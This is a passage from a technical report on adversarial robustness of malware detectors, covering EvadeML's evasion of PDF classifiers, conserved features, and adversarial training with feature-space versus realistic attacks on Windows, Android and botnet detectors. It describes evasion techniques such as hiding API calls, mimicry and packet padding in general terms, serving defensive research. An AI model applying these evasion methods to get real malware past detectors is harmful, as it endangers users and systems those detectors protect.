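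EvadeML found evasive versions of all 500 malicious PDFs in the study, for both PDFrate and SL2013 (which Xu and colleagues call Hidost). On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for SL2013. Tong and colleagues later found a fault in how EvadeML extracted features. With this corrected, the attack still got 84% of their test files past SL2013, a poor result for a detector designed to resist evasion.

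Modified files that evaded SL2013 also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but those that evaded PDFrate also evaded SL2013 for only two. Attacks on PDFrate were therefore unlikely to change SL2013's structural features enough to evade it, although an attacker who targeted those features directly did not find them much harder to change.

### Retraining on real evasive files

The most direct way to harden a detector against EvadeML is to train it on EvadeML's output. Tong and colleagues trained SL2013 on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless PDFs. They ran EvadeML on 40 of the malicious files, added the successful evasions to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrained the detector. They repeated this until EvadeML could no longer find an evasive version of any of the 40 files, which took ten rounds and about six days on two servers.

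Robustness, measured as the share of 100 other malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version, rose from 16% to 96%. On unmodified files, the retrained detector's AUC stayed above 99.9%. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many with too many false alarms to be useful, so a detector can have a high AUC and still detect poorly at the low false positive rates that real systems need.

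The 96% figure applies to an attack the detector had seen in training. EvadeML inserted objects from the same harmless PDFs in training and testing, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise material from those PDFs.

### Retraining on feature vectors alone

Tong and colleagues then replaced EvadeML with a simulated attack that changes feature vectors and never builds a PDF. If x₀ is the original malware's vector and x the modified one, the attack looks for the x that minimises

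f(x) + λ · Σ αᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|.

The first term is the detector's score. The second is a penalty of αᵢ for each changed feature i, weighted by λ. The attack starts from several random points and changes one feature at a time until no single change helps.

With equal costs for all features, retraining on these vectors raised robustness to EvadeML from 16% to 60% at best. The smallest λ, which simulates the most aggressive attacker, gave the best result, but training then took almost as long as with real files. Most of the attacked files also scored only slightly above the threshold. The AUC stayed above 99%, but detection was slightly worse at low false positive rates.

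Tong and colleagues also tried to make the penalties for changing features more realistic. They assumed that features more common in malware than in harmless files would be harder for an attacker to change, and made the penalties for those features ten times as large. Robustness fell to 10%, lower than with no defence.

Training on impossible attacks can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that a linear detector has weights of +2.0 for a script, −0.9 for fonts and −0.7 for metadata, with a constant of −0.5, and flags scores of zero or more. The malware cannot work without its script.

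| Version | Script | Fonts | Metadata | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5, flagged |
| Attack free to change everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.1, missed |
| Attack that must keep the script | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1, missed |

If the penalty is small, the unrestricted attack removes the script because this lowers the score most. The resulting document has text and metadata but no script, like a great many harmless PDFs. Training the detector to label it malicious makes the detector more likely to flag ordinary documents, and doesn't help it recognise the version an attacker could really use, a malicious script surrounded by harmless content. Tong and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment, where the simulated attacker made changes that never appeared in EvadeML's files.

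### Finding the features that the malware needs

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without disabling the malware. Tong and colleagues found these features by editing real files and running them.

They first deleted each object in a malicious PDF in turn, rebuilt the file and opened it in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously without the object, they ruled out the corresponding path. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and again ruled out the path if the malicious behaviour survived. The paths left were the conserved features of that file.

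Deleting an object also removes everything that can be reached only through it. Deleting /OpenAction, for example, also removes /OpenAction/JS. Tong and colleagues recorded these dependencies and used them when they combined the results from their 40 files into one list. They kept a path that was conserved in some files and dispensable in others unless the dispensable cases outnumbered the conserved ones by at least three to one. When they dropped a path, they also dropped those that depended on it.

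Eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved. Seven lie on the two routes, /Names and /OpenAction, by which a document can launch a script, and the eighth is /Pages. Tong and colleagues obtained Hidost's seven conserved features by applying Hidost's merging rules to the SL2013 list.

The researchers used a version of PDFrate that records only whether each item is present. They deleted the conserved objects from each PDF and noted which features changed from 1 to 0. This gave four conserved features: two for script keywords, one for pages and one for the boxes that set page dimensions. They left open how to define conservation for features with a range of values, such as PDFrate's original counts.

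### Why statistical selection chooses different features

Standard feature selection picks the features that best separate malicious from harmless files in the training data. Tong and colleagues tested this with a method that penalises a linear classifier for using many features, and adjusted the penalty until eight remained. The resulting detector had an AUC above 99% on unmodified files, but its robustness was 20%. A detector restricted to the eight conserved features had an AUC just under 95%, and EvadeML never evaded it.

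When the statistical method chose as many features as there were conserved features, it picked only three of the conserved ones for SL2013, three for Hidost and one in four for PDFrate. To include every conserved feature, it had to keep 510 features for SL2013, 154 for Hidost and 83 for PDFrate.

The method cannot distinguish features that malware usually has from features it needs to work. Missing fonts separate malware from harmless files very well, but only until an attacker adds some text. In SL2013's training data, the paths /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S always occur together. Their columns of zeros and ones are identical, so no analysis of the data could favour one over the other. Editing and running the files is the only way to learn that the malware needs the first path but can work without the second, which EvadeML deleted in some of its successful attacks.

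### Holding the conserved features fixed

A detector with eight features ignores a lot of useful evidence, and Tong and colleagues found that theirs did relatively poorly at low false positive rates. They therefore returned to the full set of 6,087 features and retrained on simulated attacks again, this time without letting the attack change the eight conserved features. In the invented example, this means training on the last row of the table instead of the middle one.

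The process took 220 rounds and produced 4,461 simulated attacks, and robustness to EvadeML rose to 87%. Tong and colleagues then added 4,496 "mimicry" vectors, each combining all the features of a malicious PDF with those of a harmless one, and robustness reached 94%.

| Version of SL2013 | Robustness to EvadeML | AUC on unmodified files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | above 99.9% |
| Retrained on real evasive PDFs | 96% | above 99.9% |
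| Retrained on feature vectors | 60% | above 99% |
| Retrained with conserved features fixed | 87% | well above 99% |
| Same, with mimicry vectors added | 94% | well above 99% |
| Only the eight conserved features | 100% | just under 95% |
| Only eight statistically chosen features | 20% | above 99% |

With 100 test files, the gap between 94% and 96% is two files. Holding eight features fixed made the simulated attack about as useful for training as the real one, and considerably faster. The sandbox was still needed to identify the conserved features, but no longer in every training round.

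Hidost's initial robustness was only 2%, even lower than SL2013's. In their 2019 work, Tong and colleagues found that retraining on unrestricted feature vectors worked for content-based detectors but was less effective for structure-based ones. Adding conserved features significantly improved the results for both.

The number of features that real attacks change in each detector may explain part of this difference. Across all their successful attacks on PDFrate, Xu and colleagues changed 68 of its 135 features, while their longest sequence of edits against SL2013 changed 23 of more than 6,000. The assumption that an attacker can change any feature is therefore less misleading for PDFrate than for SL2013.

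### Attacks outside the training data

Tong and colleagues used EvadeML both to find the conserved features and to test the result. An attack that played no part in the design would be a fairer test. For instance, the mimicry attack from the 2014 study of PDFrate mainly adds content to make a malicious PDF resemble harmless ones. It first works out a good feature vector and then edits the file to approach it, whereas EvadeML edits at random and keeps what works. Other researchers have used reverse mimicry, which starts with a harmless PDF and inserts malicious code.

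In 2019, Tong and colleagues tested their detectors against a variety of real attacks. Detectors hardened on feature vectors resisted the whole range better than those hardened on one specific real attack, which could fail badly against another. In the table above, retraining on EvadeML's files gave the best protection against EvadeML of any method that kept the full feature set, but a defender rarely knows which attack will come next. The feature vectors were less realistic but covered more of the changes another attacker might make. Holding the conserved features constant removes some of the impossible changes without tying the training to one attack.

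### Where conservation stops holding

The evidence comes from one file format and a narrow set of malware. Xu and colleagues kept less than 5% of their starting archive for EvadeML's 500 files, and dropped most of the rest because the sandbox did not detect the expected network activity. Each of the 500 exploits one of two vulnerabilities in Adobe's PDF reader, catalogued in 2007 and 2009, and the sandbox ran a reader from that period on Windows XP.

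A new vulnerability could make the list obsolete. Most of the conserved features concern scripts because these exploits need them, but Xu and colleagues point out that not all PDF malware contains a script. An exploit hidden in a malformed font, for example, might need neither /OpenAction nor /Names. A detector that relied on the old list could miss it even if the attacker made no effort to evade detection. The defender would have to obtain examples of the new malware and repeat the deletion and replacement tests.

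Even among the original files, some may not need a feature classed as "conserved". The three-to-one rule would keep a path that only 11 of the 40 files needed. The conserved list includes /Names, but Xu and colleagues had found that deleting /Names alone got one or two files past SL2013 with their malicious behaviour intact.

The tests also changed one path at a time. If a script at /OpenAction is essential, deleting it breaks the malware, but an attacker might be able to move it to /Names, which changes both paths at once. The simulated attack in training could not do this because it held both paths at their original values, so training did not prepare the detector for the change. The detector might still catch the file if it treats scripts in either place as suspicious.

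None of these procedures proves that a detector will resist untested attacks. Verified training can prove this for PDF detectors, within a stated set of edits.

Xu and colleagues were more pessimistic. They suspected that every feature of PDFrate and SL2013 could be changed without breaking the malware, and argued that detectors need a deeper analysis of what a file does. Tong and colleagues showed that a few of the existing features were more stable than that, at least for these exploits. But Xu and colleagues had good reason for their doubts. PDFrate's script count fell in 10,728 of their 16,985 evasive files, even though it seems like a feature malware could not avoid. The count could fall because PDFrate was counting a keyword, and the PDF reader would run the script without it.

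Android detectors have the same problem. If an attacker hides an API call, as Scano and colleagues did, the Drebin feature for that call is not conserved, even if the malware needs the call to work.

### Forty features for Windows executables

Attackers can easily add content to Windows programs, so there are few features they cannot change. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz therefore looked for features that are hard to change without the malware's source code, and chose 40 by hand. Some are signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature or a modified stub (the small program at the start of a Windows executable that runs under DOS). Others are quantities that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and the number of functions imported from system libraries.

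Unlike conserved features, many of these features can change in one direction. For example, an attacker can easily add a section but not easily remove one. This suits a monotone classifier, but Gimenez and colleagues also tested the 40 features with ordinary classifiers.

They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs, then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that each classifier had detected. They measured robustness as the share of these programs that the classifier still detected under every one of the eight attacks. For comparison, they repeated the test with Ember's several thousand features.

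| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, Ember | Robustness, Ember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. With the 40 features, it lost 1.6 points of AUC and let through three of the 200 programs instead of 38. The change is most striking for the nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a program according to the most similar ones in its training data. The attacks always succeeded when it used Ember's features, but only 6.5% of the time when it used the 40 instead.

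The loss of accuracy on ordinary files is harder to judge. An AUC of 94.6% means that the classifier would rate a randomly chosen harmless program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen malicious one about one time in 20. The results do not include a detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, the measure on which the PDF detector with only eight features did badly.

The attacks were also limited to 60 seconds per program, and all came from a published package for modifying Windows files. An attacker who packs the malware inside another program, as the strongest team did in Microsoft's 2020 competition, can give the detector a different set of sections and imports. An attacker with the source code can change far more, but Gimenez and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have it. They argue that this is reasonable for criminals who rent malware from its developers, but the assumption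 does not cover the developers themselves.

Choosing the 40 features took expert knowledge of Windows files and of what attackers can do, and Gimenez and colleagues say that another domain would need its own expert. They also tested an automatic method, which compares programs before and after an attack and keeps only the Ember features whose values never fell. With a random forest, this gave an AUC of 95.2% and none of the attacks succeeded, slightly better than the hand-picked features on both measures. However, the selection depended on 1,033 examples of modified malware from the same package, so a feature that never fell in those examples might still fall under a different attack.

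## Training on feature-space perturbations and testing on real attacks

Training on modified malware that existed only as feature vectors raised the robustness of Tong and colleagues' PDF detector to evasion from 16% to 60%. Other researchers have tried the same method on Windows programs, network traffic and Android apps, and reached conflicting conclusions.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training chooses its perturbations to increase the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences for neural networks and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial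 Attacks*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an example's feature vector, y is its correct label, θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation models the attacker by searching the set S of permitted perturbations for the δ that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Changing the weights creates new weaknesses, so training alternates between the two steps.

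Adversarial training for malware detection usually perturbs only the malicious examples, since the developer of a harmless app has no reason to evade detection. The training loss is then the ordinary loss on all examples plus β times the worst-case loss on the malware. A larger β gives robustness more weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

The most important choice is S, the set of allowed changes. For images, S usually contains changes too small for a person to notice. Malware has no such natural limit, because an attacker can add a thousand strings to an app without making it less harmful. Defenders therefore limit the number of features that can change, allow only additions, or set lower and upper limits for each feature.

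The five-feature detector from the start of the report shows how much the choice of S matters. If S allows any two changes, the inner search removes the SMS permission and the command execution, which lowers the malware's score from 3.5 to 0. The detector then has to learn that an app with none of the five features is malicious. If S allows only two additions, the search adds the advertising library and the maps call, as in the original example. This change is much closer to a real attack.

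With thousands of features, nobody can check every combination, so defenders approximate the inner maximisation, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss would change with each feature, steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. If features must be 0 or 1, it rounds their values at the end.

### Why defenders perturb vectors

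PGD is fast because it follows the classifier's gradient. An attack on real files can't do this because the feature mapping φ has no gradient. It has to test each edit instead, sometimes by running the file.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds. Their training set had about 6,150 malicious programs, so attacking each of them once would take about 12 seconds with PGD and more than three days with the realistic attack. Adversarial training repeats these attacks on every pass through the data.

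Adversarial retraining and adversarial fine-tuning take less computation than generating adversarial examples throughout training. Retraining generates one batch of examples, adds them to the training set and trains the classifier again. Fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and uses adversarial examples only in the later passes. Both still need adversarial examples, and realistic attacks also take a lot of expert work to build, whereas PGD is available in standard software libraries.

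### Hardening on cheap examples in three fields

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training on unrealistic examples protects a classifier against realistic attacks. In three fields, they compared classifiers hardened with unrealistic examples to classifiers hardened with the same number of realistic ones.

The Windows malware experiments used a random forest with 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file, keeps the most promising variants, and runs them in a sandbox to check that they work. The feature-space examples, which take less computation to produce, came from PGD and from MoEvA2, a search method that was run both with and without rules about valid features. One rule was that the imported functions listed individually can't outnumber the file's total imports.

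The second field was botnet detection, which means recognising traffic from hijacked computers. The classifier was a neural network trained on three sets of traffic, each from a different botnet. PGD generated the unrealistic examples. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related features together, so changing the number of packets also changes the number of bytes.

The third task was text classification, using film reviews, offensive tweets and news. TextFooler, the main realistic attack, replaces words with synonyms. DeepWordBug, the unrealistic attack, garbles individual letters. A spelling checker stopped 87% of DeepWordBug's successful adversarial examples but only 7% of TextFooler's.

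The table gives robust accuracy under the realistic attack. The unrealistic examples in the malware row are from PGD.

| Task | Realistic attack | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Botnet, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
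| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on feature-space perturbations gave no useful protection for malware, partial protection for text and full protection for botnets. (The paper gives the botnet figure as 99.70% in its discussion but 100% for all three in its results.) Training on MoEvA2's examples slightly reduced robustness to AIMED, with or without the rules.

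Realism alone does not explain this pattern. Training on PGD's botnet examples worked perfectly even though none of them satisfied the known rules for valid traffic, while MoEvA2's malware examples all satisfied the rules for program features and training on them did not help.

### How far to trust these results

The botnet result is weaker than a score of 100% suggests. FENCE produces feature vectors that should correspond to possible traffic, but the experiment did not send any modified traffic over a network. On Rbot, the detector's AUC was 63.5%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. A detector could also look more robust, with no fall in AUC, just by flagging more traffic, and over 99% of the flows in the training data were harmless. However, PGD training lowered AUC by at most 1.2 points, compared with up to 8 for training on FENCE.

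The malware experiment may have underestimated how much retraining on PGD examples can help. A random forest has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the PGD examples against a separate neural network and used them to retrain the forest. The examples therefore targeted the weaknesses of a different model. The researchers also generated each set of examples only once, whereas Tong and colleagues attacked their PDF detector again after every round of retraining. The single round can't fully explain PGD's weaker result, though, because one round was enough for AIMED's examples to help a great deal.

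The classifiers hardened with AIMED and FENCE were each tested only on the attack used to train them, so their scores don't measure robustness to other attacks. The text experiment included a second realistic attack, PWWS, which uses synonyms as TextFooler does. Training on TextFooler protected against PWWS about as well as against TextFooler itself.

### Would more examples help?

Unrealistic examples take little compute to generate, but producing more of them did not make up for their low quality. When Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, robustness to AIMED hardly changed. Extending training on garbled text from 5 passes to 20 did not help either. The researchers concluded that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, no amount of computing will change that.

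This seems reasonable if the attack keeps producing the same kinds of perturbation, since the classifier learns nothing about other kinds from repeated examples. But a fourfold increase is a fairly small test when one method is over 20,000 times faster than the other. It also doesn't test the effect of changing the attack's settings or attacking the updated model after every round, either of which could produce new kinds of perturbation.

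### Direction, distance and which features change

To explain why the three fields differed, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the perturbations' direction and distance. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They measured distance by "aggressiveness", which is how far the attack moves an example divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class.

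Suppose a real attack adds 3 to one feature and 4 to another, and a simulated attack adds 0.3 and 0.4. Their cosine similarity is 1, but the real attack goes ten times as far. If the nearest harmless example is 10 units away, the aggressiveness is 0.5 for the real attack and 0.05 for the simulated one. Training on the simulated attack would teach the classifier about the right features but might not move the decision boundary far enough.

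In the botnet data, the similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97. Much of this similarity comes from one feature that both attacks changed the most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which is normally used for encrypted web traffic. FENCE made large changes to only two features and left most of the others alone, while PGD made slight changes to almost all of them. PGD's examples could not have occurred as a whole in real traffic, but they exposed the weakness that FENCE exploits.

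The malware perturbations had a similarity of only 0.39. PGD changed nearly all the features, while MoEvA2 changed only those that describe how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed these byte frequencies and many features for imported functions, including 266 that were different in every file. It also moved the examples much further, with an average aggressiveness of 42 compared with 0.02 for PGD. The exact value of 42 is doubtful, since the published table gives it a standard deviation of zero, which is implausible for so many different files.

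This account fits malware and botnets well but fits text less well. The similarity between DeepWordBug and TextFooler was about 0.9, as high as for some of the botnet data, and the distances were almost equal, yet the protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that DeepWordBug's examples cluster in a few places, while TextFooler's are more spread out. They also measured the text perturbations in the classifier's last hidden layer, where successful attacks may look alike whatever words they changed, because they all have to push the example towards the wrong class.

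Distance is not a reliable guide either. For two of the three botnets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD, a difference the researchers treat as small. The three measures plausibly explain the results after the fact, but the researchers did not use them to predict whether training on a new attack would work.

### When an app hides its features

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on Android in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* and reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested Drebin, a neural-network version of Drebin, and MaMaDroid, a detector that models which groups of API calls tend to follow each other. They hardened each detector by retraining it over several rounds, much as Tong and colleagues had done with PDFs.

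Detectors retrained on feature-space attacks were less effective against real modified apps than detectors retrained on real attacks, and were sometimes completely ineffective. The gap reached 96%. Feature-space retraining sometimes lowered the initial detection rate. The attackers had limited capabilities, since they knew only the detector's feature set and had their own malware to work with.

Two of the attacks on Drebin give a likely reason. One encrypts text strings in the app's code. The other conceals suspicious API calls and network addresses and restores them when the app runs. The app still makes the call, but Drebin no longer extracts it as a feature, so the corresponding entry in the feature vector changes from 1 to 0.

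Many feature-space attacks forbid or penalise removing features because they assume that doing so breaks the malware. Training on these attacks can't prepare a detector for malware that loses a feature but keeps its behaviour. Allowing all removals also causes problems, because malware with no visible signs of malicious behaviour may have the same feature vector as a harmless app.

A real modified app may contain other evidence, because the code that restores the hidden calls can add features of its own. Retraining on real modified apps would let the detector learn these signs of concealment, which could explain why Berger and colleagues found that retraining on one real attack sometimes also protected against others. But they left out attacks that only add inactive code, so their results do not show how well training on feature-space perturbations works against the additive attacks it usually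 simulates.

### PAD and its learned measure of perturbations

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) justify training on feature-space perturbations with an argument much like the proof by Pierazzi and colleagues. If a detector resists every perturbation in a set defined without regard to the links between features, it also resists the real edits whose effects lie in that set, though it may be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

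The argument holds only if the detector resists the worst perturbation in the set, but in practice training uses the worst one that a search finds. PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) is designed to make this search more reliable.

PAD adds a second neural network, ψ, that measures how unusual a feature vector is. The network learns by comparing ordinary training examples with copies in which at least half the features, chosen at random, take their maximum value. A threshold τ is set so that most training examples, for instance 95%, score below it. During training, the simulated attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

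L(θ, x′, malicious) − λ · ψ(x′).

The attacker's objective rewards errors by the malware detector and penalises, with weight λ, making the vector look unusual. Both networks then learn from the result. The attacker can change any number of features, within a lower and upper limit on each.

Li and colleagues design ψ to be convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Subtracting a large enough multiple λψ from the loss leaves a function with a single peak, which a search that always moves uphill can find. Suppose the upward curvature of the loss is at most 4 and that of ψ is at least 2. With λ = 3, the curvature of the combined function is at most 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so it has only one peak. The proof requires a smooth loss, so PAD replaces a common neural network component that has a sharp corner with a smooth one.

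This guarantee covers how well the search solves the penalised problem during training, but it doesn't prove that evasion is impossible. A real attacker can choose a smaller λ, which may leave the surface with many peaks.

PAD also combines several attacks during training. At each step it calculates three versions of the PGD update: one that changes only the most influential feature, one that changes all features in proportion to their gradients, and one that changes them all by the same amount. It keeps whichever gives the best result for the attacker. The idea is that a detector trained on the strongest available mixture should also resist weaker attacks.

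PAD accepts the malware detector's label if ψ(x) is no higher than τ. If ψ(x) is higher, the vector looks unusual, and PAD accepts the label only if it is malicious. If the detector labels an unusual vector harmless, PAD returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. This will happen with some ordinary apps, and each one takes extra work.

### What PAD withstood

PAD kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 27 attacks on one of its two Android datasets, and above 81.18% against 30 attacks on the other. Its accuracy on unmodified apps fell by less than 2.16%. The tests included attackers who knew about the second network and tried to evade it.

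Mimicry is an important exception. In the attack tested, the attacker produces a version of the malware based on each of several harmless apps and uses one that evades detection. PAD did not reach the stated levels when the attacker could draw on 30 harmless apps for one dataset or 10 for the other. The attacker must be able to query the model but does not need to know its internals. The second network may help little against mimicry, because a vector that closely resembles a harmless app is not unusual.

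The main figures come from attacks that search for changes to feature vectors. Li and colleagues also used real modified apps to compare PAD with the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. PAD outperformed some scanners, including Symantec's, matched others, such as Microsoft's, and did worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The attacker knew PAD's features but not the scanners', so the test was harder for PAD. The comparison is useful evidence that PAD's robustness extends to real apps, but it doesn't show that the 83.45% figure holds for them.

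### Design choices that change the verdict

These studies differ in their features, classifiers and attacks, and in how realistic their training examples are. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues varied these choices within a single Android study. They argue that the task alone does not determine whether adversarial training succeeds.

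Bostani and colleagues used two large collections of apps and two feature sets. One set has 10,000 Drebin features, most of which are 0 for any given app, and the other, called RAMDA, has only 379. They trained linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks. The unrealistic training examples came from two gradient methods, PGD and JSMA. JSMA's examples tend to fool the classifier less decisively. The realistic examples came from PK-Greedy, a white-box attack, and EvadeDroid, a black-box attack, both of which produce working apps. They also used these two attacks for testing.

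For a neural network using Drebin's features, training on unrealistic examples gave broader protection than training on realistic ones. Training on PK-Greedy's working apps added 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's feature vectors added 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid, because the vectors covered weaknesses that both attacks used.

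When the same kind of network used RAMDA's features, training on realistic examples worked better, and training on either realistic attack gave strong protection. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a smaller, denser feature space is easier to cover, so a few kinds of real edit reach more of its weak spots. Training on EvadeDroid also improved a linear classifier's robustness to PK-Greedy by 31.7% with RAMDA's features, but by only 0.5% with Drebin's.

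How much this training reduces performance on ordinary apps depends heavily on the classifier. This table shows F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Classifier and features | Not hardened | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
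| Linear, Drebin | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |

The neural networks lost almost no F1 with any method. The linear classifier lost 13.5 points with PGD on Drebin's features and nearly 20 on RAMDA's. A linear classifier has only one weight per feature, so learning to resist an impossible combination also changes how it treats ordinary apps, whereas a neural network can treat the combination as a special case. PGD often made the linear classifiers more robust than realistic training did, but with such large losses in F1 they would be of little use. Training on realistic examples barely changed any classifier's F1.

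Training on stronger adversarial examples did not consistently make models more robust. In one set of 240 comparisons, training on JSMA gave more robustness than training on PGD in 120. Allowing the training attack to change hundreds of features brought little benefit and sometimes did harm. However, increasing the share of adversarial examples in training often made neural networks more robust, so Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that extra examples are useless does not always hold.

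Some results were also sensitive to small changes in the settings. A decision tree with RAMDA's features had a robust accuracy of 58.1% after training on PGD attacks that could change up to 50 features. With a limit of 55 it was 18.8%, and with 60 it was 49.2%, so a study that tried only one of these limits could have reported either a success or a failure.

Both teams found that training protects better when it emphasises the features that the later attack changes. However, Bostani and colleagues limited the test attacks to the same number of changes as the training attacks, and real attackers have no such limit.

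### When the cheaper training carries over

Perturbed vectors are a good substitute for real attacks if they expose the same weaknesses, even when no real sample could produce those vectors. PGD's vectors did so for botnets because one feature mattered so much to both PGD and the real attack. On Android, the best evidence that the substitution works comes from neural networks using Drebin's features. PK-Greedy adds features typical of harmless apps, a change that vector attacks can easily simulate. The evidence against the substitution comes mainly from attacks that hide features, which a set S limited to additions excludes.

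A defender can check for this kind of mismatch before deciding how to train by running the real attack on a sample of files. At AIMED's speed, attacking 100 files takes about 75 minutes, which is practical even if training on such files is not. If the real attack changes features that the simulated one never touches, the defender needs to change S. If both attacks change the same features but the real one changes them much more, a wider limit may help, although the defender should try several because the results for decision trees were erratic. The defender should then test the hardened detector on real files from an attack that was not used to set S.

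A neural network can often train on impossible examples without losing much accuracy, but a linear detector can lose enough ordinary accuracy to cancel out the benefit, so realistic examples are safer for it. *REPLICANT* describes more recent work on Android and Windows detectors as moving adversarial training into the problem space. However, training on working examples from a single attack can still leave a detector vulnerable to a different one, as the 0.3% result against EvadeDroid shows.

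## Building the rules of valid data into training and detection

Adversarial training depends on the set S of changes that the simulated attacker may make. Defenders often define S by limiting how many features change or by how much. They can make a better-informed choice for network flows and other tabular data, in which each example is a row of named quantities. Many of these quantities depend on each other, so a defender can write down rules that every real flow obeys, called domain constraints, and exclude the vectors that break them.

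### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, use four kinds of constraint:

- Mutability rules list the features that an attacker can change at all.
- Boundary rules set the lowest and highest value of each feature.
- Type rules say whether a feature is a whole number, a continuous quantity or a category.
- Relation rules link two or more features, for example by requiring one to equal the sum of two others.

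Two of their datasets come from security. The first contains botnet and ordinary traffic from the CTU University campus, with the packets, bytes and durations added up for commonly used ports. It has 360 rules and 756 features, 432 of which an attacker can change. Some of the rules prevent the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and others reflect network limits such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. The second dataset describes web addresses, half of them used for phishing, with 63 features and 14 relation rules. For instance, a hostname can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

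Rules that hold by definition are more reliable than rules inferred from the training data. A mean always equals a total divided by a count, but a range copied from the training data excludes any legitimate value that falls outside it.

### A flow of ten packets

Suppose a malicious flow lasts two seconds and contains 10 packets totalling 6,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes. The attacker has noticed that the detector is less likely to flag a flow with a mean of 900 bytes.

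| Feature | Original | Only the mean changed | Packets padded | Five large packets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Mean packet size | 600 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Duration in seconds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,750 |
| **Consistent?** | yes | no | yes | yes |

The second version is impossible because 6,000 bytes in 10 packets can't average 900. The attacker could add 3,000 bytes of padding across the existing packets, or add five packets of 1,500 bytes each. Both edits produce the desired mean, but they also raise the total bytes and the byte rate, which are side-effect features. The higher byte rate may count more heavily toward detection than the original mean did.

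A simulated attack that can set the mean independently misses this trade-off and trains the detector on the second version, which nobody can send.

### Restricting and repairing perturbations

The simplest way to apply the rules during training is to let the simulated attack change only the features that an attacker can change, and to keep each one within its valid range. Rules that relate features to each other take more work to apply because changing one feature can make another wrong.

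Simonetto and colleagues turn each relation into a penalty that is zero if the rule holds and grows as the violation gets larger. For a rule that a must equal b, the penalty is |a − b|. For a rule that a can't exceed b, it is max(0, a − b). The attack then looks for the vector x that maximises

L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where L is the classifier's loss and the sum covers every rule ω. In the example, changing only the mean gives a penalty of |900 − 6,000/10| = 300. With padding, it is |900 − 9,000/10| = 0.

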